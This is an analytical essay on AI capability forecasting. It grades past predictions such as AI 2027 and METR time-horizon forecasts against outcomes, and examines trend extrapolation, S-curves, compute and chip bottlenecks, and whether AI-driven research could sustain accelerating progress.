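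AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and a participant in the grading said in an exchange published by Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the prediction.

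The group assessed its own predictions, and the overall result depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category. An error in the graph published with the original forecast also affects the comparison. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a trajectory from the group's actual model.

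In the scenario, AI starts to take over research at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months and happen at the end of 2027. By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move the date to August 2027.

Other people overestimated the pace by more. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that METR's 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was a little over two hours, as he acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *2025 in AI predictions* collects bolder claims. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the collection marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems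 in mathematics, but none did.

### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who had come third in the 2025 survey, predicted how long METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. She put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40.

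A few weeks later METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, by then at METR, withdrew her January forecast and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She thought the 12-hour estimate was too uncertain to take literally, and was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. The January forecast may never be clearly confirmed or refuted, because METR's original suite can't reliably measure a 24-hour horizon.

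She was not unusually cautious. In an informal poll around the end of 2025, a dozen METR employees put the chance of the horizon passing 16 hours by the end of 2026 at 68% on average, and ten put the chance of it passing 32 hours at 29% on average. By May 2026, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar mistake. Its author had expected horizons on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times those on METR's tasks, and now puts the ratio at about 20. It also estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a third to a half as long as METR's. The forecast for easily checked programming was thus much too cautious, but this does not imply that models were equally far ahead in everyday work.

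In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra also revisited her qualitative forecasts. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs in the summer, she thought she had been wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

### Which way the errors ran

The table lists the main forecasts that events have tested. "Too slow" means that AI, or its effects, moved faster than the forecaster expected.

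| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | Simple code by 2024, school essays by 2026 | About 2021 and 2023 | Too slow |
| 2016 | AI researchers | Laundry folded at a shop assistant's speed by 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too fast |
| 2016 | Hinton | No need to train more radiologists | Record training places in 2025 | Too fast |
| 2021 | Hypermind | MATH at 12.7% in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
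| 2021 | Hypermind | MMLU at 57.1% in June 2022 | 67.5% | Too slow |
| 2021 | Hypermind | Altered images at 70.4% in June 2022 | Somewhat lower | Too fast |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Too slow |
| About end of 2024 | 421 respondents | FrontierMath at 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| About end of 2024 | 421 respondents | Cybench at 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
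| About end of 2024 | 421 respondents | SWE-bench Verified at 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| About end of 2024 | 421 respondents | Three companies' revenue at $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| About end of 2024 | 421 respondents | 2% of Americans most concerned about technology | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
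| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI revenue at $18 billion by end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 24-hour horizon by end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Probably too slow |

A common summary of this record is that people underestimate test scores and overestimate AI's effects on the world. The table supports the first claim moderately well. Of the 11 forecasts about what AI can do, six were too slow, four too fast and one about right. The underestimates also tended to be larger. Forecasts were 38 points too low for MATH and 20 too low for Cybench, but the two for SWE-bench Verified were about 7 and 10 points too high. Forecasts of scores improved over time. The worst misses came in 2021 and 2022, on tests where models had barely started to succeed.

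The second half holds up less well. Three of the five forecasts about effects were too fast, but both revenue forecasts were too slow, one by almost half. Revenue directly measures use, so forecasters didn't always overestimate how quickly people adopt AI. They seem to have overestimated the speed of changes that need many people or institutions to agree, such as a hospital replacing its radiologists or the public changing its priorities. A person or company can buy a subscription within minutes without reorganising anything first.

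Sixteen rows are a small sample, and they are not independent. Five come from one survey, whose respondents could all be surprised by the same event, and three come from a single scenario. The choice of rows also affects the result. People retell the MATH forecast because it failed badly, but few mention the forecast about altered images from the same contest. One analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found weak evidence that forecasters there had expected more progress than occurred, which suggests that a less selective list would lean less towards "too slow".

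In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. Its success is one reason people paid attention to *AI 2027*. But Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and nobody keeps a list of the 2021 scenarios that turned out badly.

Timing adds a subtler bias, because while a batch of forecasts is still open, most of the known errors will be forecasts that were too slow. A forecast that is too slow can be proved wrong early, as Cotra's was in February, but one that is too fast cannot be proved wrong until its deadline passes. Many of the boldest current forecasts are for 2027, so nobody can count them as errors yet.

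### Where the main forecasts stand

Kokotajlo has moved his own forecasts both later and earlier. From 2022, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most mental work, was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025 and to about the end of 2029 by that August. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought forward his median for a narrower milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

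The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

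The revision rests mainly on METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, which implies that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. *AI 2027* had forecast that level of acceleration for about five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to project when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those rare runs, AI had sped up research unusually early, so they may be a poor guide to what comes next. When they also required the runs to show a modest speed-up of 1.2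 times in May, the date moved later.

The methods' rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on the same recent figures from Anthropic, some of which are employees' own estimates. The group published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not explain why its August model had been wrong. If METR's 80% guess is too high, much of the case for 2027 weakens.

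Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that some people now treat this possibility as the default. He also thinks anyone who changed their mind because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also expects very rapid progress soon.

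Broader panels expect much slower progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts, along with a group of superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues' milestone of automating all white-collar work is nearly as demanding, so definitions cannot explain most of the gap of more than 20 years between the forecasts. The panel answered before METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

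On Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to August 2028 even as models improved. The question defines this as a single system that passes a fixed list of tests. Its old-fashioned requirements may partly explain the later date, since they include a conversation test modelled on a contest that no longer takes place.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at or above those of leading experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date but considers the prediction unlikely to come true. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. METR's finding at Anthropic already counts against that forecast, though it could still hold under a strict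 reading of "meaningfully".

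## Whether a past rate of progress can be projected forward

Most forecasts for 2027 and 2028 begin by extending a trend line. The argument behind them has these parts:

1. Measured AI capability has grown exponentially for years, at a steady or rising rate.
2. The measure tracks what people care about, such as useful work or the ability to break into a network.
3. Whatever caused the growth will persist for some years.
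4. Therefore the growth will continue for some years.

The evidence for the first premise is good. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and faster since 2024, and Epoch AI's index also began rising faster in 2024. The second premise holds fairly well for tasks that software can check, but less well for open-ended work and for the everyday requests of OpenAI's and Google's own staff. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The American space programme in Carlini's comparison also had a steeply rising budget, which stopped rising when the reasons for the spending no longer applied.

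### How far off an extrapolation usually is

Even when the causes of a trend persist, chance causes forecast errors. Suppose capability, measured in doublings, rises each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock that later years do not undo. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A forecaster averages the changes of the past m years and projects that average τ years ahead.

The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. The shocks of the coming τ years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error, where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The forecaster has also estimated the average slightly wrongly, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together,

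error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. With six years of data (m = 6), it is 1.6K two years ahead and 3.0K five years ahead. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same six years. When errors are measured in units of that estimate, the expected squared error is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3.

For time horizons, one doubling is a reasonable rough value for K. The horizon doubled about 1.3 times a year between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, and about 3.6 times a year between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

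| Years ahead | Typical error if K is known | Typical error if K is estimated | Horizon too long or short by a factor of, if K is one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1K | 1.4K | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.6K | 2.1K | 4.3 |
| 5 | 3.0K | 3.9K | 15 |

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years. Even with an error as large as 15-fold, a forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that there will be a great deal of growth, without knowing how much.

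In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested this method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in cost and projected that average up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because a year of unusually fast or slow change tends to be followed by a similar one. If the same is true of AI, the typical five-year error in the table rises from 15-fold to about 46-fold. Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though the shortfall up to 11 years ahead could have been due to chance.

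These results support extrapolating trends, but they may overstate how well it works. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record would not have known which ones to drop. They also studied costs, not capabilities, and found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the remaining 53, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while the time horizon more than triples each year even at METR's slower estimate.

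*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on effort, measured by how much of a product manufacturers have made so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Plotting AI capability against computing power instead of time may therefore reduce the error less than one might expect.

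### When models reach a month of work

The choice of doubling time matters even over short periods. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Going from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
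|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | mid-2027 | September 2028 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | September 2026 | February 2027 |

Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the date by up to a year and a half, at least as much as the choice between the two doubling times does. The required success rate shifts it further. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the 80% horizon at about three hours in September 2026, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month. Models would reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in early 2030 if it doubles every seven.

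Ho and colleagues made a similar projection from their combined benchmark score. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, it will correspond to a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential until late

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The usual model is the logistic curve, which has the same S shape as the curve for benchmark scores. Far below its ceiling it is almost identical to an exponential, and the gap between them has a simple form:

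logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − (share of the ceiling reached).

A quantity that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential trend. That gap is 0.15 of a doubling, or about 17 days of progress at the recent rate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, so no measurement of time horizons could detect a gap that small.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Time until growth starts to slow in absolute terms, at 3.6 months per doubling |
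|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 24 months |
| 10% | 10% | 11 months |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | none |

The last row is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and begins to bend towards the ceiling. A trend that looks perfectly exponential today could be less than a year from that point. A good exponential fit is therefore very little evidence against a plateau within two or three years.

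*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted curves of this kind to METR's data on 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. METR had tried a logistic curve and found an inflection point far in the future. The paper's fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past, and matched the measured horizons more closely than METR's exponential did.

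However, the logistic curve's fit was measured in minutes, so the few longest horizons decide the result, and a tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon barely affects it. Newer models also exceeded the curve's ceiling within months. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released two months before that point, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released two months after it, so the ceiling must be roughly three to five hours. METR's later estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were above that range, even at the lower ends of their intervals.

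Their second model is more interesting. It treats AI progress as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning added by reinforcement learning, each with its own S-curve:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. Ge and colleagues prove that when such curves follow one another at regular intervals, their product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. On this account, the smooth trend continues only as long as new methods keep arriving.

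The dates deserve little trust, because the model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line and was fitted to only 15 AI models. METR's November 2026 estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown after June, but it averages over earlier models, so a recent slowdown would take time to appear. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They present their curves to demonstrate how fragile such forecasts are, and the demonstration succeeds. The data are not enough to show which curve is right, so any choice between them has to be based on what is causing the progress.

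### What has been driving the growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives current rates for the main inputs:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5-fold |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

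The figures in the second and third rows multiply to 5.2, so higher spending and better chips can account for all the growth in training compute, with spending contributing far more. Epoch AI gives the 5-fold rate a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. The largest training run of known size is still that of Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's training run used, which means compute grew about 4.2-fold a year between the two models. Estimates for newer models are less certain because companies disclose so little.

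The growth rates in the first and last rows cannot both continue for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity now doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. If the computing power used by the largest training run grows 5-fold a year while that of the chips on sale grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of those chips must double every year, unless the run takes longer. A run that used 5% of them would need 80% four years later.

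Better algorithms add to this by reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates for more capable models, which range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency gives 15-fold growth in effective compute, and a tenfold gain gives 50-fold growth.

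According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning took up a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now takes up most of it. While its share was rising, the compute used for it could grow much faster than the total. If the share went from 1% to 50% in two years while the total grew 5-fold a year, compute for reinforcement learning would have grown 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. Now that it takes up most of training compute, it can't outgrow the total for long.

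If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute still produces the same gain, as it did for o1, a fall in compute growth from 35-fold to 5-fold would cut the pace of improvement by 55% and lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to eight months. This is the argument for Popst's suggestion that the speed-up since 2024 is a temporary boost. It probably exaggerates the slowdown, because it assumes that all the recent gains came from this one source and that no new method replaces it.

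After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would be about nine times longer than after two years of doubling every seven months. If growth then returned to the seven-month rate, models would remain nearly two years ahead of the old trend.

### What happens if compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from computing power spent on experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates. Given those assumptions, the two rates must be proportional, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth does too.

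They checked part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each made up of models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each doubling of compute multiplied the horizon by about the same factor, though the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. When Whitfill and colleagues put those projections into their model, the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks with 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. For 80% success, the delay was seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because AI systems reach them later, after the slowdown has begun.

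Events since then fit the model less well. Horizons have been doubling nearly twice as fast since 2024 as before, while Epoch AI estimates a single growth rate for training compute over the whole period since 2020. Companies evidently got more capability out of the same growth in compute, which strict proportionality rules out. The model also leaves out any contribution AI makes to the research itself. It may still be right about the longer run, because new methods such as reinforcement learning also need large amounts of compute to be effective.

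### What could run out

The limits most people expect are some years away. 80,000 Hours thinks the current drivers of AI progress can continue until at least 2028 and will probably hit bottlenecks around 2030.

Amodei projects that a leading training run will cost about $10 billion by around 2028, which the largest technology companies can afford. If the cost then kept growing 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $1.5 trillion in 2032, and only enormous revenue could pay for that. The leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. Four more years of that growth would bring it to around $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's current output. Assuming that AI will become useful enough to earn that much is close to assuming that its progress will continue.

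TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced capacity to them. Once that share doubles, further growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours estimates that ASML's output might allow chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year instead of three- to fivefold, and progress that used to take two years would take three to five. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, it would take about eight years if compute growth drops from 5-fold to 1.5-fold. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether algorithms can keep improving without more compute.

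At the current rate of sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40%. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. But they cannot get it quickly, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Companies must therefore already be building most of the data centres they will use in 2028.

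**Data and researchers.** Reinforcement learning has eased the shortage of training text for tasks that software can check, but much less for other work. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If each discovery makes the next one harder, steady progress needs ever more researchers, and the supply of talented people will run out unless AI can replace them.

A curve fitted to past progress gives no information about whether developers will pause, and most published forecasts assume they won't. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, two weeks delayed progress by about an eighth of a doubling, too little to see on any chart. A six-month halt across the industry would delay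 it by 1.7 doublings, leaving the horizon at less than a third of what it would otherwise have been.

### Whether AI research can keep the growth going

AI might overcome some of these limits by improving itself. Wu, Cunningham and their co-authors ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. They require the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

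- the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become, in per cent, for each 1% of extra research effort
- the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch index
- the number of index points gained per unit of efficiency, where a unit is an improvement by a factor of about 2.7.

They estimate the first factor at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate the actual figure at around 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

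At 15%, each extra point makes research productive enough to yield one more point, so the process sustains itself. At 9%, the first point yields about 0.6 of a point, which yields 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. Feedback below the threshold therefore makes progress much faster, but progress can't keep accelerating on its own.

The comparison of 15% with 9% depends on uncertain figures. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate collected in the paper, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI would already be past it. If research inputs have been growing fivefold a year rather than threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Such growth is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also uncertain, because it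 comes from people's impressions of their own work. METR (2026), a short note on the paper by two of its authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

They also describe how an acceleration could start and then fade. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that part, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of these have little room to grow. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

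The speed of progress does not show whether this process has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which also models this feedback, finds that progress can be very fast without being self-amplifying, and that it can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. If companies share or copy one another's improvements, the industry as a whole may cross the threshold for self-amplifying progress even though no single company has.

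### What each reading predicts for 2027 and 2028

To compare the rival accounts, the figures below give them the same starting point. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months for the rest of the year, it would be about 90 hours at the end of 2026. The figures are calculated from there, except for the S-curve, which has its inflection in June 2026 and so can reach only about twice that month's level. For AI-driven research, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a rate chosen only for illustration.

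| Reading | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Horizon at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is an S-curve, and no new method follows | about 60 hours | about 60 hours |
| The boost from reinforcement learning ends, and doubling takes seven months again | 1.8 working months | 5.8 working months |
| The recent rate continues, and bottlenecks arrive around 2030 | 5.5 working months | 4.6 working years |
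| AI-driven research shortens each doubling | 7.8 working months | 62 working years |

The S-curve gives the clearest prediction, which is that horizons on METR's tasks will not be well above 60 hours in 2027. If they are, either reasoning had more room to improve than Ge and colleagues' fit implied, or something new is driving progress.

The other three would be hard to tell apart at the end of 2027, because the longest of their horizons is about 4.4 times the shortest. That ratio is close to the typical error of a two-year forecast and smaller than the width of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. A bottleneck around 2030 would have little visible effect in either year, so two more years of rapid growth would not be evidence against one.

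Projections for the end of 2028 differ enormously, but the scale may no longer be usable by then. Nobody can time a person on a task that takes 62 years, and even a task of several months is too expensive to test on many people. 80,000 Hours gives about a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI transforms the economy or science within a few years, 30% to a slower one that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

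Direct evidence about what drives progress could show which reading is right sooner than another point on the curve would. Wu, Cunningham and their co-authors most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research budgets are split among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The companies could measure all of these and safely publish much of the data, but so far have released only parts of it.
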